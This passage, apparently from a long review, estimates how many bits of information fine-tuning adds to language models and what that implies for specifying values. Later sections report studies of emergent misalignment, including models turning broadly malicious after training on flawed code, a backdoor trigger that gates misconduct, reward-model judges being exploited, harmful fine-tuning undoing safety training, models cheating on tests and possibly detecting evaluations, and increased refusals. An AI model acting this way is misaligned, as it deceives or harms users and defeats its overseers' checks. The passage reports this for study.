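*C*(*T* at δ | θ) ≤ *C*(*T* at δ) ≤ *C*(*T* at δ | θ) + *K*(θ) + a small constant.

### Three kinds of short program

As with description length, experiments can give only upper limits, each from a working program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built their programs in Python and counted the bits in the script and in any data or parameters stored with it. They treated standard software libraries as free. Their programs came in three kinds, which correspond to the three arguments for the hypothesis:

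- **Compressed training data.** The program stores some examples and repeats the fine-tuning when it runs. Before each training step, the current model's own predictions serve as the code for compressing the next batch, so examples that the model finds predictable take up little space.
- **Small adapters.** The program stores a set of extra parameters and attaches them to the unchanged model. One version gives each parameter 16 bits, and another also learns how much precision the parameters need.
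- **Compressed prompts.** The program stores a few examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and places them before every question.

Prompts gave the shortest programs but modest gains. Training data did best at middling lengths, and adapters gave the longest programs.

Without adaptation, the pretrained models correctly answered between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2 per cent. Much of that program is code, and even running an unadapted model takes a script of 2,952 bits, so the improvement added only about 1,400 bits. A program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard measure of overlap with reference translations.

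Higher scores required far more bits. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4 per cent on GSM8K with about 1.2 million bits, so the last six percentage points took some 275 times as many bits as all the improvement before them. Even the longest programs did little better. Supporters and critics of the hypothesis had each described part of this curve, in which a few examples give most of the improvement and the rest takes far more examples.

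The instruction-following test, IFEval, consists of requests such as explaining a concept in lowercase letters or without commas, and a program checks whether each reply complies. The best scores took somewhat more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. This upper bound on the information needed is probably loose. The researchers had another model write the training replies and kept those that passed the checks, so training also teaches that model's choice of words, which is unrelated to following the instructions.

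One earlier test of the hypothesis retrained only a model's output layer. The model did not learn to reason well, which the researchers took as evidence that learning to reason is not superficial. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that output-layer training produces longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives, so the failure may reflect the training method. The weak results from reward heads on frozen networks need similar caution.

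### The same tasks before and after post-training

To find out where the information comes from, Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements with random, pretrained and post-trained versions of Olmo3-7B and of SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters. The table gives some of the best scores and the approximate program lengths at which the models reached them.

| Starting model | Mathematics | Bits | Instructions | Bits |
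|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, random | 1.1% | – | 26.6% | – |
| Olmo3-7B, pretrained | 67.6% | 5 million | 68.5% | 25 million |
| SmolLM3, pretrained | 58.4% | 50 billion | 49.6% | over 10 million |
| SmolLM3, post-trained | 82.8% | 10,000 | 70.5% | 10,000 |

With random parameters, no tested program came close to solving the mathematics problems. The 26.6 per cent score on instructions probably means little, since gibberish can satisfy an instruction to avoid commas. After pretraining, high scores were possible but took millions of bits or more. After post-training, adding more than about 10,000 bits to the program made almost no difference for either model.

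The estimate of 50 billion bits is much too high. The program stores every fine-tuned parameter, so it is as large as SmolLM3 itself at 16 bits per parameter. The whole mathematics training set compresses to about 30 million bits. A program that stored this data and repeated the training should produce the same parameters and be less than a thousandth as long.

The short programs for post-trained models are also less surprising given the data used in post-training. Olmo3's developers used 45 billion tokens of post-training data across the model family, and SmolLM3's used 37.5 billion. Both datasets included training material for the mathematics and instruction tests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the drop in program length, and they added curves for translation and a sentence-inference task to help separate the effects. Post-training had moved most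 of the task information that a pretrained model lacked from the program into the parameters. Developers install the intended goal during post-training, so the pretrained models are the relevant starting point for estimating how many bits that takes.

The unconditional complexity is unknown even for grade-school mathematics. Estimating it would require a short program that solves the problems without a pretrained model, and nobody knows how to find one. Without that estimate, we can't calculate how much information about the task the pretrained model contains.

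### Information that carries over to new examples

Donoway and colleagues also define excess description length, which is narrower than the length of the label list because it covers only the information that helps with new examples. They explain it with a story about a sender and a receiver.

Alice has trained a model and wants Bob to have an exact copy. They both have the starting model, the training code and the inputs, but only Alice has the labels. Alice sends the labels one at a time, using the current model's predictions to encode each one. Bob decodes the label, and they both train their copies on it before Alice sends the next. Labels take fewer bits to send as the model improves. Once Bob has all the labels, he can repeat the rest of the training without further messages.

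Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of label *i* just before the model trains on it, and let *L* be the finished model's average cost per label on new examples. For *n* labels,

total cost = Σ log₂(1/*p*ᵢ),

excess description length = total cost − *nL*.

Suppose Alice sends four labels, and the model assigns them probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2 as she sends them. They take 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits, or 7 bits in total. If the finished model needs one bit per label on new examples, four new labels would take 4 bits. The excess description length is therefore 3 bits, which estimates how much predictive information the model absorbed. Bob needed all 7 bits to rebuild the model, so the upper limit on its conditional description length is 7 bits.

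If the labels are coin tosses, the model can memorise them but cannot predict new ones, so the excess description length is zero on average. This makes the measure useful for noisy human comparisons. Donoway and colleagues analyse only supervised fine-tuning and leave reinforcement learning and preference optimisation for later work, but reward models are trained to predict labels by supervised learning. A reward model that starts at chance has a loss of one bit per comparison. One as accurate as InstructGPT's still has a loss of about 0.85 bits at the end of training. If the loss never rises above one bit during training, the model can absorb at most 0.15 bits per comparison, or 15,000 bits from 100,000 independent comparisons.

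The measure depends on the training method. If the learning rate is too low, early labels keep taking many bits to encode, which can inflate the result. The measure also does not show whether the model's predictions improved because it grasped the task or because it picked up a superficial regularity.

### Eliciting and teaching

Fine-tuning elicits a capability if the model already had it and only needed steering towards using it, and teaches the capability if the model lacked it. Scores alone can't distinguish the two cases, because a model that has a skill but doesn't show it may start with the same score as a model without it. To tell them apart, Donoway and colleagues use the excess description length per example and how it changes as the training set grows.

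Suppose a model has to learn 100 unrelated facts. Each example concerns one fact chosen at random, and an answer takes two extra bits to encode if its fact is new to the model. A second model knows all the facts but not whether to answer in English or French. Its first answer takes one extra bit to encode, and after that it knows which language to use. The figures for the first model come from a formula in Donoway and colleagues' paper.

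| Training examples | 100 new facts: total bits | Per example | Choice of language: total bits | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 180 | 107 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.001 |

When the model has to learn the facts, the bits per example rise at first. An early example is surprising, but its fact seldom comes up in new questions, so little of that surprise turns into better predictions until the model has covered many facts. Later examples mostly repeat known facts, so the bits per example fall. When the model only has to choose a language, the bits per example fall from the start.

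Donoway and colleagues preview experiments on arithmetic and reasoning in which these patterns appeared across several model families. In one experiment, they first taught a model multiplication written with the usual operator. A related task that had previously needed teaching then showed the elicitation pattern, and the information required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper that appears to report these experiments in full, adds reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It finds that a few bits from a single example can sometimes elicit a large share of a model's best performance, while teaching takes orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level.

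Learning the format of an answer can distort the measurement. A model may quickly learn to write "The answer is" before each answer and only later learn to get the answers right, so the bits per example can fall and then rise. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the bits in the answer itself. This is easy for a sum but hard for an assistant's reply, because people also judge its tone and layout.

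Nobody has published such a curve for human preferences, but Stiennon and colleagues' reward models improved by only about one percentage point with each doubling of the data. Either elicitation or the final stage of teaching would produce such diminishing returns. An earlier rise could also have gone undetected, because the measurements began at 8,000 comparisons.

### Updates of a few hundred bits

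Adapters give another way to limit what fine-tuning adds, because one can simply count the parameters. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a model's large matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *AB*.

If *A* has *r* columns and *B* has *r* rows, the update has rank *r*. A smaller *r* means fewer parameters. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives the adapter sizes for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters. At rank 32, the adapter has about 81 million parameters, or 1.3 billion bits at 16 bits each. At rank 1, it has 2.5 million, or 40 million bits.

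Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, found a way to make the update far smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds it from fixed parts:

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ.

The matrices *U*, Σ and *V* come from a standard decomposition of *W*, and the *P* matrices are random, so a short program can recompute all of them from the model and a random seed. Training changes only the numbers *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ, which many layers can share.

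Training 13 parameters, stored in 208 bits, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent. In each of three passes through 7,500 problems, the model wrote four solutions per problem, and each solution was graded right or wrong against an answer key. This produced 90,000 grades, each carrying at most one bit. Listing the grades would take over 400 times as many bits as storing the finished update, so the number of training signals can be a very loose upper bound on how much information training added.

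Morris and colleagues also trained the model on a harder set of problems and tested it on six collections of mathematics questions. They took the scores for the untrained and fully trained models from an earlier paper.

| Trained parameters | Bits | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.3% |
| 13 | 208 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 3,136 | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 1.6 million | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 122 billion | 55.2% |

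Training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the improvement, and training 196 produced 87 per cent. The gains were uneven. On GSM8K, the model in this set-up already scored 88.2 per cent before fine-tuning, and training 13 parameters added less than four points.

The small updates worked only with reinforcement learning. When the same researchers trained the model to imitate written solutions, updating 13 parameters raised its GSM8K score to only 83 per cent, and updating 120 raised it to 84. Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model imitating a solution has to store details of its wording along with the useful part, because nothing distinguishes the two. In reinforcement learning, rewards reinforce whatever leads to correct answers, and irrelevant differences between solutions average out over many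 attempts.

The starting model had already been through post-training, so these 208 bits belong with the short programs for post-trained models. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed around ten times as many trained parameters and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues theorise that the model already has the required knowledge and only its style has to change, perhaps towards longer solutions. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5 per cent of their best performance, which fits this theory.

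*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, supports the same conclusion. It reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, those parameters hold 160 to 1,600 bits, plus a few for the random seed that selects them. Recovering 95 per cent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The starting point was a pretrained model, so post-training cannot explain the result.

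A parameter count still overstates the information in an adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained adapters on random sequences and found that each adapter parameter on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could store at least 2 bits, compared with the 16 bits it takes up in a file. Elicitation appears to use much less. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters start to perform worse than full fine-tuning when they must store about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for an elicited skill, compared with more than 1 bit for a taught one. At those levels, an adapter file for an elicited skill is at least 160 times larger than the predictive information in it.

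The length of the loading code matters more when fine-tuning trains very few parameters. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments, the script for loading an ordinary LoRA adapter took 8,376 bits, about 40 times the length of the 13 parameters. The limit of 208 bits leaves out this code, which is reasonable when comparing two goals that the same code could install, but not when stating the length of a complete program.

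### One bit per parameter

Another approach is to compress the difference between a model's parameters before and after full fine-tuning. A 2024 method called BitDelta reduces this difference to about one bit per parameter with little loss of performance. Its developers took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information.

One bit per parameter is a very loose limit for a single skill. For SmolLM3, it is three billion bits, about a hundred times the size of the model's compressed mathematics training data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that compressed weight differences produce programs that are neither short nor accurate enough to compete with other programs. The limit is even looser for preference learning, where one early summarising model learned from only 65,000 labels.

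The compressed weight difference may be more useful for describing the whole of post-training. At one bit per token, Olmo3's 45 billion tokens of post-training data would take about six times as many bits as storing one bit for each of its seven billion parameters. If BitDelta works as well on such a model, the compressed difference could be the shorter description, unless a few instructions and an existing model are enough to regenerate most of the data.

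### Missing measurements for honesty and harmlessness

All these figures are for skills, and nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement in bits for honesty, harmlessness or human preferences. Instruction following comes closest, but a model can follow an instruction such as avoiding commas without any concern for the person who gave it.

Some older experiments fit the definition. For example, Askell and colleagues' fourteen conversations amount to a prompt program of about 27,000 bits, which made a pretrained model somewhat more helpful, honest and harmless. But there is still no systematic search for shorter programs and no curve relating program length to score. Such a curve would show whether harmlessness resembles GSM8K, where about a thousand extra bits bring most of the improvement.

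Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure is hard to apply to honesty because it needs a scoring rule. An answer key is enough to score arithmetic, but people or a reward model have to judge honesty, and the shortest program that gets a high score might exploit the judge's mistakes. The researchers propose a different use in AI safety, estimating how much easier a dangerous task becomes when a developer releases a model's parameters, but this too would measure skill.

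### How easily later training displaces fine-tuning

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that further training tends to undo alignment before it damages what a model learned in pretraining, because the alignment dataset is much smaller. In the paper's formal model, a network of limited size has to compress several datasets at once. If the pretraining dataset is *k* times as large as the alignment dataset, adding a small third dataset worsens the compression of the alignment data roughly *k* times as fast as that of the pretraining data. For Olmo3, with 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 45 billion of post-training data, *k* would be about 130.

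The theorem assumes that the model learns from all the data together, whereas developers train in stages. Ji and colleagues therefore ran two kinds of experiment. In one, they fine-tuned three Llama models on general instructions, truthful answers or safe replies, and saved three successive versions of each. They then trained earlier versions on the replies of later ones, and vice versa. Moving back towards the pretrained model gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although in one the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the replies are, so a lower loss may mean that the earlier versions' replies were easier to predict, not that the model was returning to its earlier behaviour.

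In the other, more direct experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe replies, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. During the unsafe training, safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Models trained on more safe replies started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The initial fall was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

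These results support the claim that a little training can undo alignment, but they fit the proposed explanation less well. On a simple reading of the formal model, training on more safe replies should have made the alignment last longer. Ji and colleagues argue that the models with more safety training had moved further from the pretrained model and so reverted faster. They acknowledge that their theory assumes a particular distribution of the data, and that they have not tested the theory across all of pretraining and alignment.

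Ji and colleagues measured losses and safety scores, not program lengths, so their results don't give a number of bits for safety. Even if later training quickly displaces the information that fine-tuning added, that doesn't show the information was simple. A little careless training can erase a long memorised poem from a model without changing the poem's description length. However, a change that takes few bits to make also takes few bits to undo, because anyone who has the matrices *A* and *B* of a low-rank update can subtract *AB*.

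## Whether the estimates measure the goal or a pointer to it

Most of the small figures so far, from 208 bits for a mathematical skill to 65,000 for a summarising model, take a trained network as given. Call the intended goal *G* and the pretrained model *M*. The inequality for the novel and the library then becomes

*K*(*G*) ≤ *K*(*M*) + *K*(*G* | *M*),

up to small terms. Access to *M* can't make *G* harder to describe, so *K*(*G*) is also at least *K*(*G* | *M*). Between those limits, the pointer's length says nothing about the length of the goal.

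Suppose a definition of helpful, honest and harmless conduct takes 50 megabytes when written for a computer with no prior knowledge, because it has to explain what a person is, what a promise is and why people resent being misled. If a 16-gigabyte network already contains almost all of this information, developers supply only the remaining two kilobytes, as a pointer. But they might also supply two kilobytes if the full definition took only three kilobytes. The data efficiency would be the same in both cases, even though one definition is about 17,000 times as long as the other.

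The theory of description length has a formula for the missing quantity. Apart from terms that grow only with the logarithm of the lengths involved,

*K*(*G*) = *K*(*G* | *M*) + [*K*(*M*) − *K*(*M* | *G*)].

The bracketed term is the number of bits someone would save in describing the model if they already had the goal. The saving is almost 400 million bits with the 50-megabyte definition and 8,000 bits with the three-kilobyte one. Nobody knows the figure for a real model, for the same reason that nobody knows the unconditional complexity of grade-school mathematics.

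The pointer reply makes a testable prediction. If the pointer is short because the concept is already in *M*, a model that lacks the concept should need a longer one. The evidence is consistent with this: the thousand bits of text that worked for a 175-billion-parameter model were not enough for smaller ones, and short programs achieved almost nothing with networks whose parameters were random. Millidge, commenting online as beren, contrasts values already in the base model, which "merely have to be given primacy", with an arbitrary morality that appears nowhere in human writing. Training a model on such an invented morality and comparing the bits required would be a direct test. The comment also weakens the support for Millidge's other claim, that values are simple, because if fine-tuning only has to give existing concepts primacy, the few bits it needs are no evidence about how complex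 those concepts are.

### An elephant in a single number

In some networks, moving the internal state along one direction makes the model behave better or worse on many subjects at once. People who think values are simple cite this, reasoning that a very small part of the network must contain the model's understanding of morality.

Critics object that the same reasoning would imply that the concept of an elephant is simple. A network that knows about elephants probably has a direction for "elephant", and a single 16-bit number can record how strongly a text activates it. An alien who had never heard of elephants couldn't learn what one is from that number. Sending the alien the direction wouldn't help either because, like a reward model's head, it has meaning only inside its own network. Likewise, a direction for goodness gives a position on a scale that the rest of the network defines.

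Defenders answer that the definition must then lie in the parameters the direction acts on. An eight-billion-parameter model stored at eight bits per parameter takes eight gigabytes, and that space also stores French grammar and Roman history, so they conclude that a decent approximation of goodness takes less than eight gigabytes. They also guess that if someone ranked all possible actions by goodness and applied principal component analysis, fewer than ten components would account for most of the variation.

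The ceiling is sound, and the smallest Skywork reward model lowers it to 1.2 gigabytes for whatever that model scores correctly. But the same argument applies equally to other concepts, such as elephants, so it can't show that goodness is simpler than they are. A tighter figure would require knowing what fraction of a network deals with goodness. That fraction could include only what goodness adds to the network's other concepts, or it could also include the concepts goodness depends on. Similarly, the definition of "uncle" is short in a dictionary that already defines "brother" and "parent", but long if it has to define those words too, along with sex, birth and family. Goodness might add little to a network that already represents pain, consent and promises, yet take many megabytes to describe on its own.

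### The cost of building the pointer

A short pointer is useful only once something has built the list of concepts it refers to. Critics of the pointer reply say that pretraining only changes when the information is supplied. They argue that pretraining has to settle the same questions a full specification would, and that a lower limit on the total number of bits applies whichever stage supplies them.

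Defenders grant this and reply that bits are easy to get from pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that one pretraining token carries no more than about 16 bits, enough to pick it from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a machine can check may yield a single bit after thousands or even millions of tokens. Context makes most tokens predictable, so the real figure for pretraining is lower, but even two bits per token is 2,000 times as much as one bit per thousand tokens. A corpus of 30 trillion tokens contains up to 480 trillion bits, more than a hundred times what a trillion-parameter network could store at 3.6 bits per parameter.

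The two sides are counting different things. Critics count all the information needed to describe the goal, which supporters of the pointer reply also expect to be large. Supporters count only the information developers have to add, which excludes most of the corpus because developers didn't have to write it. A corpus describes liars about as fully as honest people, and a model needs to understand both to predict the text well. More text of the same kind improves the model's idea of honesty without making the model honest, so developers have to add the information that selects honesty.

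Work on how two parties come to agree gives some idea of how much shared background saves. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers a person and an AI who exchange messages about a task that could be in any of *D* states. They want their estimates of some value to differ by no more than ε, with a chance of failure below δ. If they start with the same prior beliefs, an earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that they need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however large *D* is. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,000, ignoring constant factors. Nayebi drops the assumption of shared beliefs, and the procedure then takes on the order of

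*D* + 1/(ε²δ²)

messages. A task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states, so *D* swamps everything else.

Pretraining on human writing presumably brings a model's starting beliefs closer to those of the people who train it, which would help explain why a few thousand comparisons have such a large effect. The parallel is loose, because a message may carry more than one bit. The formula also gives only a sufficient number of messages, and some procedures may need fewer. Nayebi also proves a lower limit, which rules out a speed-up when the number of separate tasks grows exponentially. If human values consisted of a huge number of unrelated objectives, this result would support the critics.

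### A name that the process cannot use

A short name for a target helps only if the process that has to hit the target can use the name. Some critics illustrate this with a biologist, Alice, who wants cattle stem cells that will grow into edible tissue in large vats. She estimates that the cells need about 500 particular gene variants. Reading a genome costs a billion dollars in her world, so she can only grow a batch, see how it turns out and breed from the best. When she selects for meatier tissue, she also selects for cancer-like growths.

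Her colleague Bob then finds a published formula that scores any genome for this purpose. He tells her that the target is no longer complex, because the phrase "the genome that the formula rates highest" now specifies it. Alice agrees that a random program on her computer has become much more likely to print the right genome, but she is growing cells, which have no access to the formula. If each variant has an even chance of turning up, a cell still gets all 500 about once in 2⁵⁰⁰ tries. Picking the best of a thousand cell lines supplies at most ten bits per round, and some of those bits select for tumours.

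The analogy explains why Yudkowsky can accept that language models understand human values and still think the complexity of those values matters for what an AI comes to want. A concept in the world model shortens *K*(*G* | *M*), just as Bob's formula shortens the description of the genome. That doesn't mean gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, will connect the concept to the model's motives.

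Defenders reply that Alice is in the position people expected AI developers to be in around 2008, when nobody knew how to direct a system through its own representations. Developers now have several plausible ways to do it. The evidence favours the defenders on this point. A constitution names a concept for a model in plain English, and training on the resulting judgements changes what the model does. Stem cells cannot be instructed in a comparable way. But the experiments measure behaviour, and Alice could also have bred cells that looked like good meat in her tests without being good meat.

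In *the big picture of alignment talk part 1*, alignment researcher John Wentworth describes the central challenge as getting enough bits of information about human values to narrow a search down to acceptable solutions. A commenter objected that the bottleneck is instead aiming a powerful AI at any chosen outcome, which nobody knows how to do. Information about what people value is easy to get, the commenter argued, because pointing a camera at almost anything in the world provides some.

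Wentworth answered that a bit is the ability to halve a search space, so data that can't narrow the search towards human values contain no bits about them. On this view, the hard part is getting bits that are "about" the right thing. The commenter had used "bit" to mean the capacity of a channel, while Wentworth meant what the receiver can do with the data. A count of labels measures capacity, so it would be the same whatever the labellers were judging.

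### A one-line reward and a vast value function

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its reward, which fits on one line, was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. After training, its network could evaluate how promising any position was, and those evaluations take up millions of bits. Reversing the sign of the reward takes one more bit and would train a player with superhuman skill at losing.

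Some writers see the brain in the same way. Its innate reward function might be dozens or hundreds of lines of pseudocode, while an adult's preferences take at least millions of bits to describe. Optimists conclude that a simple reward is enough to produce human values, and that a developer could therefore find one too. Critics reply that a different innate reward would have produced a very different adult, and that nobody has written down the one that works. A few hundred lines of pseudocode is only some thousands of bits, but there are so many possible texts of that length that the right one could still be hard to find.

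The file for AlphaZero's network is millions of bits long, but the network's description length is far smaller. A short program can regenerate the network, as with the robot that learned backflips. DeepMind ran this computation, so the program isn't one of the absurdly slow descriptions that Yudkowsky excludes. If a system makes all its own training data, a short reward implies a short description of the values it learns.

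The inference breaks down when the data come from outside. For a child or a language model,

*K*(learned values) ≤ *K*(reward) + *K*(experience) + *K*(learning procedure) + a small constant,

and the experience can be enormous. Wentworth draws the same line between human values and their generators. The genome is small, so whatever it contributes to values can't be more complex than tens or hundreds of components, each about as complex as a rough face detector. The values themselves can still be complex, because the generators take in a great deal of data from the world. Wentworth hopes that if researchers identified the generators, an AI given data like a human's could reconstruct human values, to within the differences found between people in similar surroundings.

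Commenters doubted that one can separate the generators so neatly. Thyroid disorders change people's moods and so the values they express, so genes for the thyroid matter too, even though they don't build the brain. Culture also matters, since Stone Age people with much the same genes presumably held different values. A language model's experience differs from a child's even more than a Stone Age childhood differs from a modern one. The model learns from what people wrote down, and training rewards it for accurate prediction. Any concept of goodness it forms comes from that experience, and a short pointer can only select from the concepts the model has formed.

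### Narrow training and broad misconduct

If fine-tuning mostly selects among dispositions a model already has, training on a narrow set of examples should sometimes change its behaviour on subjects outside those examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that language models trained to write code with security flaws also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, even declaring themselves to be Nazis. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reproduced it with every dataset tried in nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, though the effect was weaker in the Gemma models. Even a one-billion-parameter Llama model gave misaligned answers up to 9 per cent of the time, while 95 per cent of its answers stayed coherent.

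Soligo (2025) asks why a model would become bad in general instead of just learning the task in the dataset. Examples of flawed code fit two models equally well: one that writes flawed code but is otherwise pleasant, and one that is malicious throughout. The examples therefore carry no bits about which to become, just as the cheese preferences fit two different values. If the model becomes bad in general, that has to come from the pretrained model or from the tendencies of the training procedure.

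The most telling variation Mowshowitz describes in *On Emergent Misalignment* used lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, and it too produced some misalignment. Three digits carry about ten bits, and a reader can take them as a hint about character only by knowing the Book of Revelation or the date of a terrorist attack. In another variation, models learned to write malicious code only when the prompt contained a trigger, and their wider misconduct also appeared only with the trigger, so a pointer can evidently include a condition. Mowshowitz also observes that the rates were nowhere near 100 per cent. Even when asked what they would do as ruler of the world, models gave misaligned answers only about half the time.

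One account of these results is that pretrained models can play many personas and that training selects one. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) reviews the evidence for it. Wang and colleagues found directions in a network's internal state that correspond to toxic personas, and pushing the state along them made models misbehave on many kinds of task. Dupré la Tour found that training on bad advice had suppressed features linked to explaining and giving advice, and that reactivating them made the models behave well again. The good disposition had therefore survived the bad training, as expected if the training had changed which disposition was active without changing the dispositions' content.

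Johnson offers an explanation without personas, in which fine-tuning on a sample makes the model more likely to produce that sample and anything that resembles it, in proportion to the resemblance. Training on malicious Python code for logging users in would raise the odds of malicious Python most, malicious code in other languages somewhat less, and malicious answers about other subjects a little. This would explain the modest rates, and it fits the trigger experiment too, since a prompt with the trigger resembles the training prompts more closely. But what counts as a resemblance depends on what the model learned in pretraining, since as raw text 666 is closer to 665 than to a villain's speech. Johnson's account therefore still relies on information in the pretrained model, even though it doesn't need a single concept of evil.

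Experiments in other languages could help to tell the explanations apart. Double, another online commenter, suggests training a model on malicious code in Arabic, talking to it in Arabic, and seeing whether it becomes "Arabic-misaligned" or misaligned in the English way. Double strongly expects such experiments to show that models have no unified representation of goodness. If so, a pointer would have to be longer, because it would have to pick out the intended concept from many local ones.

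Two other doubts concern the size and cause of the effect. Much of the strongest evidence comes from models trained on bad advice in one area and tested with open-ended requests for advice, a task fairly close to the training. The spread from code to conversation is weak by comparison, so a sceptic can read the results as showing how poorly misalignment crosses domains. Low-rank updates might also contribute to the effect, because an update with few parameters might be too small to encode a narrow rule and so encode a broad one. They can't be the whole cause, since *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* also reports the effect when training adjusts all of a model's parameters.

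### Training for beneficial traits

If bad conduct spreads from narrow examples, good conduct might too. Qureshi (2026) discussed this possibility in an interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, and Jagadeesh and colleagues tested it. They wrote descriptions of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and of twelve domains, such as law and engineering. A language model turned pairs of descriptions into realistic conversations with criteria for grading the replies. In one conversation, a director wants brighter lights on a fleet of 620 warehouse robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, which would mean updating the robots' firmware while most of them are working. To reply well, a model has to look for a safer way to impress the visitors and state plainly what risk remains.

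These conversations replaced 5 per cent of the data in an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run. A comparison model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The model trained with the conversations scored higher on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty gains and three declines were statistically significant.

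The experiment that most closely parallels emergent misalignment trained a model only on conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by 11.3 points on average. On programming problems with no honest solution, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6 to 40.0 per cent. On a general misalignment test taken from Betley's work, it gained 3.7 points, which could be chance. Another model, trained without any conversations about health or science, still gave better health advice.

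Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same multi-domain conversations, changing only the grading so that it rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. This model showed no significant improvement on ten representative tests, while the model graded on the traits improved on seven. The improvement therefore depended much more on the content of the grading than on the subjects of the conversations. That content came from fifteen trait descriptions and a language model's interpretation of them in each case. As with a constitution, people wrote a small part of the specification and a model supplied the rest.

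This fits the view that training selects among dispositions the model already has. A health conversation has no information about how to cheat on a coding problem, so the link between the two must already exist in the model. But the link may be less remarkable than it seems, because admitting that a medical study can't be verified and admitting that a test can't be passed without cheating both call for honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their tests may share such features with the training data, and they count this as part of their hypothesis that good conduct varies in relatively few ways.

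Their own measurements support a mild version of that. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.107. The first principal component accounted for 28 per cent of the variation, against 15 to 21 per cent for shuffled scores. The scores therefore share some structure, but this component leaves most of the variation unexplained. Newer models also tended to score higher on the traits, so part of the shared structure may reflect general progress.

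Other explanations account for some of the improvement. The trait-trained model refused 23.9 per cent of the alignment questions, against 13.2 per cent for the comparison model, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had answered. It may also have become better at noticing when it was being tested. It did better on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real users' conversations, but by an average of only 3.6 points, so noticing tests may still explain part of the effect.

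Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the trait-trained model to give bad medical advice, and did the same to a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The two models' scores for health advice on one benchmark fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the general misalignment test, the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.08 and the other's by 0.36. Any reinforcement learning might have had this protective effect, since the comparison model had received none. Either way, a disposition that takes few bits to select can still be hard to remove. Someone who has the update can subtract it, but reversing it through harmful training requires finding a change that undoes it.

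*What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, calls emergent misalignment a minor piece of good news because it suggests that developers may be able to tune weak AIs to behave well in many ways at once. But the page expresses strong doubt that the "goodness" direction in such a model is "the real deal", meaning something a superintelligence could safely pursue to the limit. The experiments can't resolve that doubt, because they test the model's concept of goodness on cases where people's judgements are fairly clear.

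### Which quantity answers which question

The disputes are easier to settle when each has its own quantity. In the third row of the table, *S*ₜ(*G* | *M*) is the length of the shortest dataset that makes a particular training process *T*, starting from *M*, produce a model with goal *G*.

| Question | Quantity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How long is a description of the goal from nothing? | *K*(*G*) | The size of a complete reward model, if its scores are right |
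| How many bits select the goal after pretraining? | *K*(*G* \| *M*) | Label lists, constitutions and short fine-tuning programs |
| How much data does one training process need? | *S*ₜ(*G* \| *M*) | The number of comparisons used with a stated method |

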